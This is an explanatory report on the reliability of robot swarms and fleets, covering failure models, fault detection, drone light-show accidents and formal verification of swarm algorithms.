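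If each robot has a probability $p_6 = 0.1$ of dying and $p_1 = 0.001$ of becoming an anchor, the best size is between three and four robots. Adding robots makes it less likely that all of them die, but more likely that at least one becomes an anchor. The model overstates the harm from anchors, since a single one never stopped the e-pucks, and understates the harm from deaths, since it assumes one survivor can do the whole job. Winfield and Nembrini also warned about the result.

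Each robot may also become less reliable when a designer divides a fixed budget among more of them. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) compares how well one capable robot and groups of simpler ones cover an area. When the failure rate rose quickly with the number of robots, the single robot eventually did better than every group. However, the comparison assumes that the single robot never fails, which removes the main reason for sending a second one.

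### What a central controller changes

A centrally controlled fleet needs its controller as well as enough robots. If the two fail independently, its reliability is a product:

$$R_{\text{fleet}} = R_{\text{controller}} \times R_{\text{robots}}$$

A swarm has no permanent controller, so its reliability is just $R_{\text{robots}}$. Removing the controller helps more when the controller is unreliable. If the controller's reliability is 0.90 and the robots' is 0.97, the fleet's reliability is 0.87, and removing the controller raises it to 0.97. If the controller's reliability is 0.99 and the robots' is 0.51, removing the controller raises the result only from 0.505 to 0.51, so the money is better spent on the robots.

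An engineer can also improve the controller by adding a spare. The redundancy formula does apply here, because one working controller is enough. Two controllers that each fail once in ten missions have a combined reliability of 0.99 if they fail independently and the switch between them works.

$R_{\text{robots}}$ may differ between the two designs, although the comparison so far treats it as the same. A controller that receives reports from every robot can detect that one has stopped and plan around it, whereas each e-puck could detect only that something nearby was flashing. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a centrally managed fleet of 96 robots whose software checks that each robot's control process is running. During one run, robot 20 lost the link to a motion sensor in its base at 11:24 and was working again at 11:37 after a restart. The other robots kept working in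 the meantime. They were all collecting experience for training, which is parallel work, so the episode is not evidence that central control would keep a team working after a failure if its members depended on one another.

Designs between a swarm and a centrally controlled fleet can also recover from some faults. Zhu and colleagues, whose robots form temporary hierarchies, simulated 65 robots that all lost their vision or their radio for up to 30 seconds. The hierarchy re-formed in every trial, and no more than three robots stayed behind. These faults ended by themselves, so they are easier to recover from than a robot that stays in one place and keeps signalling.

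### Robots that notice a faulty neighbour

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which robots detect and isolate failing members. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) lists several approaches. In one, inspired by fireflies, robots tell the swarm about faulty members. In another, a robot compares a neighbour's behaviour with a simulation of what that neighbour should be doing.

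Robots can detect a dead neighbour by its missing signal, but an anchor keeps signalling. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, tried to detect anchors by sight. A moving robot with only a camera struggles to tell whether a neighbour is stuck, because its own motion makes everything around it appear to move. Their robots therefore alternate between moving and pausing, as young locusts do. Each pause lasts a little over half a second, and a neighbour that does not move at all while the robot watches is suspected of being stuck.

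Healthy robots also pause, and two that pause at the same time may each flag the other as faulty. In a simulated swarm of 40 robots with no faults, each robot wrongly flagged an average of 1.7 neighbours per cycle. When robots avoided every flagged neighbour, the swarm split into groups heading in different directions. The remedy was for robots to choose at random at each step, with equal probability, whether to treat a flagged neighbour as faulty or as normal.

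Shefi and colleagues simulated swarms of 25, 40 and 60 robots with none, 10% or 20% of them stuck, and repeated each setting 50 times. Without pauses, the healthy robots' headings became less aligned as the share of stuck robots rose. The same share appeared to reduce alignment more in larger swarms, which fits Bjerknes and Winfield's expectation. With pauses, the robots stayed at least as well aligned in every setting, and the advantage grew with the number of faults. Because the method keeps part of the swarm standing still at all times, a swarm with few faults moves more slowly than it would without pauses.

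Once robots have found a failed neighbour, they may be able to move it. Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025) tested this in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*, using real robots that fetched magnetic pellets from the end of a tunnel just wide enough for two. Three robots worked, and a fourth lay switched off across the middle of the tunnel. The fourth robot was a serious obstruction, although the beacon experiment suggests that a failed robot that sends no signals should do little harm.

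The working robots could not communicate or see the failed one. Each kept a record of where it had bumped into other robots, and repeated contacts at the same place suggested that one was stuck there. A robot on its way out would then push the stuck robot towards the exit, but give up if it made no progress. After 30 minutes, these robots had collected nearly twice as many pellets as robots that only tried to get past the stuck one. Robots that only tried to get past tended to push it deeper into the tunnel.

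Aina and colleagues ran only three trials of each method, and the failed robot ended up in a clearly better position in two of the three. The method works poorly when the failed robot is in a dead end, and they expect crowding to make it harder to use with more robots. In this setting, adding robots could therefore both increase the number of failures and make the method less effective.

### Servicing robots before they fail

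Many robots fail gradually, as dirt builds up on motors and sensors. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) describes a method for catching this early. Each robot records five-second samples of its speed, turning and power use. It then checks whether a pattern is common in its own recent behaviour but rare among its neighbours. If so, the pattern's score rises, and the robot counts as faulty once the score passes a threshold. To find sensor faults, the method looks for pairs in which only one robot can detect the other.

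In simulations of up to 20 foraging robots that were all wearing out, the method kept the group at 70% to 97% of its fault-free performance on average. It detects faults by comparing each robot's behaviour with that of its neighbours, so it cannot easily detect a fault that most of them share. It also needs at least five robots to work reliably, so a larger group does have an advantage in this respect.

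*Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) compared two responses to a detected fault. Robots either drove back to base for service while they still could, or shut down where they were while a replacement set out from base. Groups of 5, 10 and 20 simulated robots gathered items for 15 minutes, in an open arena or one with three corridors. Some groups knew their positions throughout, while others had to keep an unbroken chain of robots back to base and stopped if they lost it.

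Shutting a robot down solves the anchor problem, but the robot is still an obstacle. Working robots spent longer near it as they steered around it, so they were more likely to fail there, and clusters of stopped robots grew. These clusters could completely block the corridors. Sending replacements made this worse, because each one could become another obstacle.

In the open arena, with known positions and the realistic fault detector, groups whose robots drove back for service collected 64% to 137% more than groups whose robots shut down. Part of that gap arose because the detector raised the alarm early. An early alarm helps a robot get home, but under the shutdown policy it stops robots that could have kept working. When O'Keeffe gave the shutdown policy perfect fault detection at its best setting, the difference in the same arena was 6% or less in either direction. Early service also lets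 the operator reuse the robots.

In the chain tests, five robots were too few for the task, and they got stuck with the chain stretched to its limit. With so few robots, early service did much worse than shutdown in the open arena, because a replacement sent out after a shutdown could use the chain that the remaining robots still formed, and it often collected items for a while before it got stuck too. In the corridors, each healthy robot in a group of ten typically collected four items when nothing failed, and none when a fifth of the group had motor faults. In a group of twenty, the healthy robots collected five each in both cases, presumably because the group had enough spare robots to keep the chain connected.

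### Faults that come and go

Some faults, such as a position reading that is briefly wrong, disappear before anyone can find them. *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) studies these faults in formations where each robot gets position data from one or two others, in a hierarchy with a leader at the top. Each robot sets up backup routes to the leader through different neighbours before a fault occurs. It compares the data from its usual source with the data from the backups. If at least half the comparisons indicate a fault, the robot switches to a backup, and it switches back once the readings settle.

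The researchers simulated 20 robots and compared their method with a central monitor that gathered all the measurements at the leader. With one faulty source, the robots detected about 22% of faults when faults were rarest and about 90% when they were most frequent. Their detection rate was within a few percentage points of the central monitor's at moderate fault rates, but 10 to 30 points lower when faults were rare or communication was noisy. The gap matters because engineers hope that faults will be rare in normal operation.

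In a simulation of 200 robots, each robot had a 10% chance of a fault every second. Without the method, nearly the whole formation broke up within 25 seconds. With it, almost every robot kept its place until a 20-second burst raised the fault rate to 35%. About half the robots were lost by the end of the burst, and just over 30 were still in formation after 100 seconds. The robots detected a larger share of the faults during the burst, but so many more faults occurred that undetected errors kept building up.

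These results assume that the leader never fails and that every robot has at least one fault-free route to it. Adding robots can provide more routes, but every route ends at the same leader. The hierarchies of Zhu and colleagues can replace a leader that drops out. Oğuz and colleagues leave to future work the partial failure in which a leader remains in its role but occasionally sends wrong positions.

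## What have accidents with large robot fleets shown?

In drone light shows, dozens or even hundreds of aircraft have failed within minutes of one another, but estimates of a group's reliability, including the k-out-of-N formula, usually treat each robot's failure as independent of the others. The best-known mass failures happened in Melbourne in 2023, Orlando in 2024 and Sydney in 2026. All three involved scripted fleets, although investigators and journalists call them "swarms".

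### Melbourne: wind above the limit

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a pilot and copilot launched 500 small quadcopters over Victoria Harbour before a football match. Within three minutes, their ground station had lost contact with almost 400 of them. The most detailed account is *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published at the end of its investigation. The bureau had a recording of the pilot's screen and the crew's conversation.

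Each drone weighed 725 grams and flew through a list of timed waypoints, at times only 1.5 metres from its neighbours. It measured its position to within centimetres by satellite, using corrections from a receiver on the ground. It had no sensor for detecting other drones, so only accurate positions and timing kept the drones apart.

The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 metres per second at ground level. The pilot asked what the wind would be at show height, and the copilot replied that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock. The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to test the wind, but its checklists did not mention this. The pilot had also spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show clear of a boat's mast, and the port had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes.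 The pilot answered "terrified" when the copilot read out the last checklist item, which was the pilot's confidence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch |
| 18:30:35 | The ground station shows a wind of 9.9 metres per second |
| About 18:31:10 | More than 120 drones have reported that they are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The fleet starts to move out over the harbour, as scripted |
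| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into one another |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot tries to make the fleet hold position, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second command gets through, and the first autopilot failure appears |
| 18:32:15 | Ten drones report autopilot failures |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

As the drones moved out over the water, the wind rose to 18.5 metres per second, more than twice the limit. The command to hold position did not help, because their motors were already at full throttle. Most sank towards the water while still following that command. In all, 427 drones fell into the harbour, and divers recovered 236 of them.

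Nobody was hurt, but the pilot had left a gap of only 47 to 54 metres between the show and a public jetty, when the operator's approval required at least 70. The ATSB calculated that containing the drones in winds of twice the limit would have needed a gap of more than 100 metres.

The crew's screen displayed the wind speed throughout the flight. The software calculated it from the drones' tilt, motor speed and drift. But the reading was in a corner of the screen and had no alarm, and neither pilot knew it was there. Both said later that they would have ended the show if they had seen it.

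Even without that reading, the pattern of errors suggested a cause outside the drones, because more than a hundred went out of position within a minute, not just one as might be expected from a fault in a single drone. A central ground station is well placed to detect such a pattern, although this one was not programmed to. O'Keeffe's neighbour comparisons could have missed the problem, because most of the drones were drifting in the same wind.

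The crew could order the drones to hold position, land or return, individually or all together. Returning the whole fleet at once would probably have caused more collisions, because the drones could not detect one another on the way back. The pilot therefore tried to bring back the worst-affected drones individually, but lost contact too quickly for that to help many of them.

### Orlando: one wrong setting

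On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew a holiday show of about 500 drones in light wind at Lake Eola in Orlando. The drones did not rise in even layers, some collided as they moved towards their first picture, and dozens fell. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

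The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* gives two early explanations for the drone show accident. The crew had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and the show's centre was misaligned. Aircraft logs also showed that the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees.

According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the board's later report named the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the launch site. The centre in the software was about 5 metres off, so the system assigned drones to the wrong paths, and several crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones.

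The 7-degree misalignment also brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators, which is roughly how far a rotation of that size moves a point 150 metres from the pivot.

The drones had a geofence, a virtual boundary meant to stop them from straying. It didn't protect as intended because the rotation had moved it closer to the audience too. Its buffer was also set to 5 metres instead of the 1 metre that Sky Elements had adopted twelve days earlier. A safeguard positioned using the same settings as the flight paths cannot protect against an error in those settings.

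A drone could not have detected this error by checking whether it was on course, because a drone can follow a wrong stored path perfectly and still fly into another drone. The NTSB describes no sensors that would have let the drones detect one another.

Before launch, about five drones failed to load their data, so the crew rebooted the fleet and removed two that still showed faults. Everything else on the screen was green, but a green light can only mean that a drone has loaded its instructions, not that they are right for the site. Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the settings independently, but has since introduced one.

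After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones by eye and on his screen. He decided that continuing the show was safer for the audience than pausing it and recovering drones in mid-air, partly because of the steps a recovery would involve and the paths the drones would have to fly. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident. This is consistent with his judgement, but nobody can know what would have happened if he had paused the show.

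### Sydney: a reported radio disturbance

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones came down during a show over Cockle Bay, part of the Vivid Sydney festival. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) gives the fleet size as about a thousand. According to DroneXL (2026), 83 fell into the water and six onto the boardwalk, and nobody was hurt. The organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

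The operator, SkyMagic, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency". In a statement quoted in *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* (Nelson, 2026), the company said that the affected drones had lost positional accuracy and started failsafe landings. If that is right, each affected drone itself detected that its position was no longer reliable and began to land without waiting for the pilot, even though the fleet was flying a scripted show.

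A failsafe landing makes sense for one drone that has lost its position, because it could hit another drone or the crowd if it kept flying. When dozens land at once, the result depends on what is below them, which at Cockle Bay was mostly water.

SkyMagic said no drone left the safety boundary. A witness told the broadcaster ABC that the drones looked well outside their flying zone and that one fell within metres of people he was with. SkyMagic has a commercial interest in its version, and the witness may not have known where the boundary was. The drones' flight records would therefore be much better evidence than either statement.

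The ATSB opened an investigation using interviews, video and flight data, which it expected to complete in the last quarter of 2026. Its investigation page gives no findings on the cause, so the operator is still the only source for the radio explanation. That explanation also does not show why only about 9% of the drones came down.

### The beta-factor model

Failures on this scale must have been connected, because chance alone cannot plausibly account for them. In Orlando, about 48 drones came down. If each of 500 drones had an independent 1% chance of failing during a show, five would fail on average, and the probability of losing 48 or more would be less than one in $10^{30}$.

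Robot failures can be connected in two ways. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes many robots fail, as the wind did in Melbourne. In a cascade, one robot's failure causes the next, as when a falling drone hits the one below. Both happened in Orlando, where a shared wrong setting put drones on crossing paths and the collisions then brought drones down.

Reliability engineers often describe common-mode failures with the *beta-factor model*, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s for backup equipment. Let $p$ be the probability that one robot fails during a mission, and let $\beta$ be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause shared by all the robots. The shared part has probability $\beta p$. The remaining part, $(1-\beta)p$, is independent for each robot. The probability that all $N$ robots fail is then approximately

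$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^N$$

Suppose $p = 0.01$ and a tenth of failures are shared, so $\beta = 0.1$. The shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009.

| Robots | Probability that all fail, if failures are independent | Probability that all fail, if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
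| 10 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.001 |
| 500 | $10^{-1000}$ | 0.001 |

Adding a second robot cuts the risk to about a ninth. A third cuts it by only another 7%, and further robots make almost no difference, because the probability cannot fall below $\beta p$. Halving $\beta$, the share of common failures, would halve the remaining risk. An engineer could try to lower $\beta$ by, for example, giving the robots two unrelated ways of finding their position or having a second person check the settings.

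The model is too simple in assuming that a shared cause stops every robot. The wind in Melbourne brought down 85% of the fleet, while Orlando and Sydney each lost about a tenth. Robots that are lower, better sheltered or closer to a transmitter can escape a shared cause, so the model will overstate some losses. The value of one tenth for $\beta$ is only an illustration, and would differ between a windy harbour and an indoor arena.

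The chance that all robots fail is also the wrong measure of risk to people nearby, because a partial failure can injure them. In Orlando, roughly nine drones in ten finished the show, but one of the others hit a child. A larger fleet can make a common-mode failure more dangerous for bystanders, since a cause that brings down a tenth of the drones drops 50 from a fleet of 500 and 100 from a fleet of 1,000.

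### What local collision avoidance would have changed

The three shows might have ended differently if each drone had been able to detect its neighbours and steer around them, as the robots in a flock do. How differently depends on whether the drones could still manoeuvre and still had reliable information.

Collision avoidance between drones would probably have helped most in Orlando, where the wind was light, the motors worked, and the immediate problem was drones on crossing paths. Drones that gave way to one another could have prevented many of the collisions, perhaps including the one that led to the boy's injury. The show would still have been about 18 metres too close to the audience, because avoiding other drones does not require a drone to detect where the spectators are.

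In Melbourne, collision avoidance would have had little time to work. While the wind was only slightly above the limit, some drones could perhaps have steered around others that had drifted. If the drones had been able to detect one another, recalling the whole fleet at once might also have been safer. But a drone already at full throttle has no power left to dodge, and once the wind reached twice the limit, most of the fleet would probably have come down even without collisions.

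The close spacing would also have made avoidance harder. The outdoor quadcopters that Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew needed about 1.5 seconds to reach a new velocity. Two drones 1.5 metres apart and closing at 1 metre per second would meet in that time. For avoidance to work, a show would therefore need drones that change velocity faster or wider gaps between them, which would make the picture coarser.

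In Sydney, the value of collision avoidance would have depended largely on how the drones detected one another. The flocking quadcopters of Virágh and colleagues exchanged their positions by radio. A radio disturbance that makes those positions wrong or stops the messages disables avoidance as well as navigation. Cameras or short-range distance sensors would not depend on the radio, though they might have trouble with bright lights at night. Either kind of avoidance could keep a landing drone from hitting those below it, but could not restore its position.

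Replacing the script with a full swarm would have removed only some of these causes. Drones that held their places relative to their neighbours would depend less on a centrally entered show centre. But they would have faced the same wind, and someone would still have had to enter the audience's location. An error in that boundary could reach every drone, as the rotated geofence did.

### Fleets on the ground

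Accidents with wheeled robots have tended to differ from drone accidents because wheeled robots can usually stop when something goes wrong. Mejias and Roberts note that an aircraft cannot simply pull over.

Robots can still collide under central control. In July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where the online grocer Ocado uses a central system to direct robots that pass within centimetres of one another. The collision started a fire, which forced Ocado to evacuate the building and cancel customers' orders. Although only three robots collided, the whole fleet had to stop because it shared the building.

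Some failures have stopped many robotaxis in the same fleet. A robotaxi fleet falls between a centrally controlled fleet and a group of independent machines, because each car steers and brakes with its own sensors and computer but relies on a central service for support. In June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages reported by WIRED. The cars could brake safely without the server but could not get off the road, so some blocked streets.

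A power cut that darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025 had a similar result, though no server had failed. The cars of Waymo, another robotaxi company, could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a remote centre a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

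The Waymo case was a common-mode failure that tests with single cars would miss. A single car that requests help at a dark junction gets a quick reply, but when many cars reach dark junctions in the same hour, their requests queue for the same remote staff. A larger fleet makes the queue longer unless the support centre grows with it or the cars need less help. Waymo said it would change its software so that cars could cross such junctions more decisively when they had information about a power cut.

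At least in the short term, stopping was safer for the passengers in these cars than driving on without support. For everyone else, the danger depended on where the cars stopped. A stationary taxi that is only a nuisance in a side street could lead to someone's death if it blocks a fire engine. The engineers of a ground fleet therefore need a plan for where the robots stop, as well as a reliable way to stop them.

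### Limits of the accident record

None of these cases involved a flat swarm. The drone fleets were scripted, the warehouse robots were centrally directed, and the robotaxis depended on central support. Flat swarms are rarely deployed outside laboratories and trials, which may be the only reason they have had no comparable accidents.

Accident reports also leave out the flights that went right, so three shows that went wrong cannot give an accident rate for drone shows, let alone a comparison with another design. Light shows are also unusual because they fly hundreds of aircraft close together near a crowd of spectators with cameras. A swarm that lost half its robots while mapping an abandoned mine might never make the news.

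A clean record can also mislead. Before the Melbourne accident, the pilot had flown 32 training and public shows with that type of drone without incident, and the ATSB considered that this experience may have made a bad result seem unlikely. Even if the chance of an accident were 9% per show, a pilot would have about one chance in twenty of flying 32 shows without one. Many of those shows were probably also flown in gentler weather, so they are weak evidence about the risk on a night when the wind was close to the limit.

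A swarm would depend on much the same people and procedures as the fleets in these accidents. Someone would still have to decide when to launch and where the robots may go. In Melbourne, the crew launched under pressure from a client and a fixed harbour closure, and in Orlando nobody independently checked the settings. To separate the effect of the control design from these causes, engineers would have to fly the same drones on the same task, with the same crew and wind, using central control in some trials and local rules in others.

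## Can a swarm's behaviour be proved safe before it is deployed?

Trials and simulations cover only the runs actually carried out. A warehouse system that jams in a few runs out of 96 could easily pass a dozen tests. In formal verification, engineers instead describe the robots mathematically and try to prove that a property holds in every run the description allows.

The usual method for swarms is model checking, in which a program searches every state of a mathematical model to see whether a stated property always holds. A state is a complete description of the modelled swarm at one moment, with details such as where each robot is, which way it faces and what it is doing. The program starts with all the permitted initial states, works out every state that could come next, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. If the property can fail, the program prints a counterexample, which is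 a run in which the property fails. Otherwise, the property holds for the model, though the real robots may differ from it.

### Two properties in temporal logic

Engineers usually write the property in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment from now on", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment". "No two robots ever collide" becomes

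$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{pos}_i = \text{pos}_j) \quad \text{for every pair of robots } i \neq j$$

where $\text{pos}_i$ is the position of robot $i$ and $\neg$ means "not". "A separated robot always eventually rejoins" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\neg\,\text{con}_i \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{con}_i) \quad \text{for every robot } i$$

where $\text{con}_i$ is true while robot $i$ has enough neighbours in radio range. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot that rejoins after a week satisfies it.

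The collision formula is a *safety property*, meaning that something bad never happens, so a single collision disproves it. The rejoining formula is a *liveness property*, meaning that something good eventually happens. No finite run can disprove it, because the robot might still rejoin later. The model checker therefore looks for a loop of states that the group could repeat forever without the robot rejoining.

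In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues wrote out a swarm's rules and goals in this way. They argue that designers need both safety and liveness properties, because a swarm that meets its safety properties may still do nothing, and liveness properties don't rule out unsafe behaviour. Robots that never leave their chargers, for example, would avoid collisions but get no work done.

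A model checker can also report success because the property is too weak for its purpose. If "enough neighbours" means one, a swarm of four that splits permanently into two pairs satisfies the rejoining formula, since every robot still has a neighbour. Winfield and colleagues noticed the same problem in a stricter version that requires $k$ neighbours, which the swarm could satisfy after breaking into separate groups of $k + 1$.

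### How the number of states grows

Each extra robot multiplies the number of states, a problem called *state explosion*. Suppose one robot has 300 possible states, roughly the number produced by 36 floor squares, four headings and two modes. Two robots then have 90,000 combinations, and ten have $300^{10}$, or about $5.9 \times 10^{24}$.

If the robots are identical, the model need not record which robot is where. It only has to record how many are in each state, which leaves

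$$\binom{300 + 10 - 1}{10} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{18}$$

combinations. A much cruder model counts only how many robots are in each of three modes, such as searching, carrying and resting, and that leaves 66.

| What the model records | States for ten robots | Time to visit them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| The state of each individual robot | $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ | About 190 million years |
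| How many robots are in each of 300 states | $1.9 \times 10^{18}$ | About 60 years |
| How many robots are in each of three modes | 66 | Less than a microsecond |

The smallest model has lost the robots' positions, so nobody can use it to find out whether two of them will collide.

These times apply to a program that visits states one by one. Many model checkers store large sets of states as compact formulas and process a whole set at once, which can be much faster. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) reports checking a model of five robots with $2.76 \times 10^{34}$ states in a little over three minutes, but the program ran out of time with seven robots.

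### Model-checking a real swarm algorithm

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues model-checked the *alpha algorithm*, which engineers had already run on real robots. Each robot drives forward and regularly counts the neighbours that answer its radio call. If the count falls below a threshold $\alpha$, the robot turns round, since it is probably leaving the swarm. Once the count recovers, it turns in a random direction, which keeps the swarm from bunching too closely together.

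The robots in the model occupied a square grid whose edges wrap round, so that a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot had one of four headings and one of two modes, so $r$ robots on an $n \times n$ grid have $(8n^2)^r$ states. Two robots on a 5 × 5 grid have 40,000 states, three have 8 million, and three on an 8 × 8 grid have about 134 million. Dixon and colleagues stopped at three robots, for which some searches took several hours on a desktop computer.

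They checked the rejoining property for every robot. With $\alpha = 1$ and all the robots moving in step, it held in a swarm of two robots but failed in a swarm of three. In the counterexample, two robots drive north, one behind the other, while a third starts beside them and heads south. After one step the third robot is out of range. It turns round and follows, but all three move at the same speed, so it never catches up. The two in front still have each other as neighbours, so their rule doesn't make them turn back.

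Doubling the radio range did not fix the fault. Raising $\alpha$ to two did not fix it either, because all three robots could then end up driving in the same direction forever, with none of them in range of both the others.

The robotics researcher Julien Nembrini had already found this weakness, which appears when a single link joins a robot or a group to the rest of the swarm. He designed a successor, the *beta algorithm*, to deal with it. The model checker therefore found a real fault, and a separate simulation with the same starting positions reproduced it. This is good evidence that the method can find design errors, even in a model with only three robots. It is weaker evidence about how often a swarm of forty with a higher threshold would lose a member, because a counterexample proves that something can happen but not how likely it is.

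The result also depended on the order in which the robots moved. Dixon and colleagues first let each robot move at its own rate, because real robots share no clock. The property failed even for two robots, in runs where one robot took many steps while the other stood still. It also failed when the robots took turns, and held for two robots only when both moved at the same time.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that a model of robots moving in step best described the real swarm, because the real robots travel at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per step. They also preferred it because the other versions of the model produced failures they would not expect from the real robots. Their choice is reasonable for healthy robots, but a robot with a worn motor or a slow radio might behave more like the other versions.

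### Calculating probabilities

Many swarm rules involve chance, so a yes-or-no answer is less useful than a probability. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used the probabilistic model checker PRISM on robots that search for food and bring it to a nest. Their model records only how many robots are in each of five modes, so they could cover swarms of 100 to 500 robots.

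They found a probability of 0.59 that the swarm would keep at least its initial energy from 2,000 seconds until the end of the run at 10,000 seconds. This single figure covers a range of swarm sizes and every probability of finding food from zero to one. In their simulations, however, the swarm gained energy when the probability of finding food at each step was above one half, and lost energy when it was below. An operator who has some idea of the food supply would therefore learn more from separate results for each level.

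The model also moves the average number of robots between modes at each step, rounded to a whole number. If a tenth of 200 searching robots are expected to find food in a step, exactly 20 do. This leaves out the unlucky streaks that could matter most to someone assessing safety.

Statistical model checking runs many random simulations and counts how often the property holds, which avoids building the full set of states. *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (Herd, Luck and colleagues, 2015) proposes it for estimating how likely emergent behaviours are in safety-critical swarms. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, 2016) used it alongside exhaustive search on flying robots that look for a target the way ants look for food.

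The number of simulations needed does not depend on how many robots or states there are. To estimate a probability to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being further out, it is enough to run

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

simulations. An estimate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, for ten robots or for ten thousand, although each run takes longer with more robots.

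Rare accidents are much harder to rule out. If $n$ runs produce no collision, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the probability of a collision is below about $3/n$. Showing that the probability is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a collision. More runs also don't correct an error in the simulator, because the error affects every run. For example, the drone simulator that Verdoucq and colleagues used put the flocking threshold at roughly half its real value.

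### Proofs for any number of robots

A safety proof for a swarm of exactly ten robots no longer applies when one breaks down or two more join. Engineers therefore want one proof that covers swarms of every size, and they use *parameterised verification* to look for one.

No general method can determine whether a swarm will be safe at every size. The problem is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every rule the robots might follow and every property to be checked. Researchers trace this result to Apt and Kozen's *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986). It holds because a group of robots could in principle act as a computer, with each robot storing one piece of the memory, so that more robots allow a longer calculation. Suppose an engineer programs the robots to collide only if the calculation finishes. Proving that no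 swarm of any size collides would then mean proving that the calculation never finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide whether every calculation finishes.

A particular swarm can sometimes be proved safe even though the general problem is undecidable. Kouvaros and Lomuscio consider swarms of identical robots that have a finite number of states and interact in a few permitted ways. Some of these swarms have a *cutoff*, a size $c$ such that a property holds for every larger swarm if and only if it holds for $c$ robots. An engineer then needs to check only the sizes up to $c$.

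To find a cutoff, Kouvaros and Lomuscio build an abstract model that follows a few robots individually and records, for the rest, only which states have at least one robot in them. This record has a limited number of possible values, however many robots there are. If $c$ real robots can reproduce all the abstract model's relevant behaviour, adding more robots produces no new relevant behaviour.

For one setting of the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the cutoff was three robots. Establishing this took about nine minutes, and checking the three-robot swarm took 15 seconds. The robots in that swarm could lose contact permanently, so those in every larger swarm in that model could too. Dixon and colleagues could not show this because they checked one size at a time, so their three-robot result left open the possibility that a few more robots would fix the fault.

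Not every swarm has a cutoff, and the search for one may never end. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore check only whether a given property holds in all swarms above some size, using a procedure that always finishes. They used it to check whether robots running a simplified beta algorithm would eventually form one permanent cluster, with every robot knowing that it was connected to all the others. They calculated a threshold of 16 robots and concluded that the property fails for every swarm of that size or larger.

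This may be less damaging to the beta algorithm than it appears. In the simplified version, a robot turns back when fewer than a threshold number of its neighbours can still detect a lost robot. Kouvaros and Lomuscio set that threshold to zero. A count can't be below zero, so under the rule as worded, the robots in the example never turned back.

In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano extended these methods to faulty robots. They took a food-gathering swarm and added a fault that sometimes makes a moving robot drop its food. For swarms of any size, they calculated the greatest probability of delivering two items within a given number of steps. This probability fell as drops became more common, but with enough time it was still high unless the robots dropped their food every time. The abstract model had about two million states, and the calculation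 took less than seven minutes.

However, the greatest probability is the best case across all the orders in which the robots might act, and an engineer who needs assurance would want the lowest probability. The fault is also mild, because a robot that drops its food doesn't get in the other robots' way. A partial failure like that of the e-pucks that stopped moving but kept signalling would be a more demanding test.

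*Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, gives an automatic procedure for checking the rules a swarm uses to reach agreement, for any number of robots. Esparza's *Keeping a Crowd Safe* surveys how much computation it takes to decide whether any member of a crowd of identical programs can reach an unsafe state.

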